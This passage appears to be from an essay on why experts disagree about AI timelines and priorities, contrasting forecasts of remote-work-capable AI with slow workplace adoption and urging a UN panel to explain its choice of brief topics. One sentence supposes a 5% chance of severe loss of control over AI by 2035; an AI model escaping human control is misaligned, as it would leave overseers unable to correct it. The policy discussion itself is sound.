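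People sometimes seem to disagree about timing because they are forecasting different events. Mowshowitz could be right that AI capable of all remote work might exist within a year even if Narayanan is right that most offices will take decades to change. They do disagree about whether such AI would speed up its own adoption, for example by doing the reorganising that companies now find slow. Neither panel has estimated this effect, though governments planning for jobs need that estimate more than another forecast of when AI will reach a given test score.

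Better forecasts wouldn't settle the disputes about priorities. Even if everyone agreed on a 5% chance of severe loss of control by 2035, a health ministry with no tools in its patients' languages could still reasonably address that gap first. Similarly, Thompson and Kapoor expect much the same slow effect on jobs but want different laws. The UN Panel can't resolve such choices with data, but it makes one whenever it picks the subject of a brief. It could explain each choice and tell governments which subjects it has postponed.
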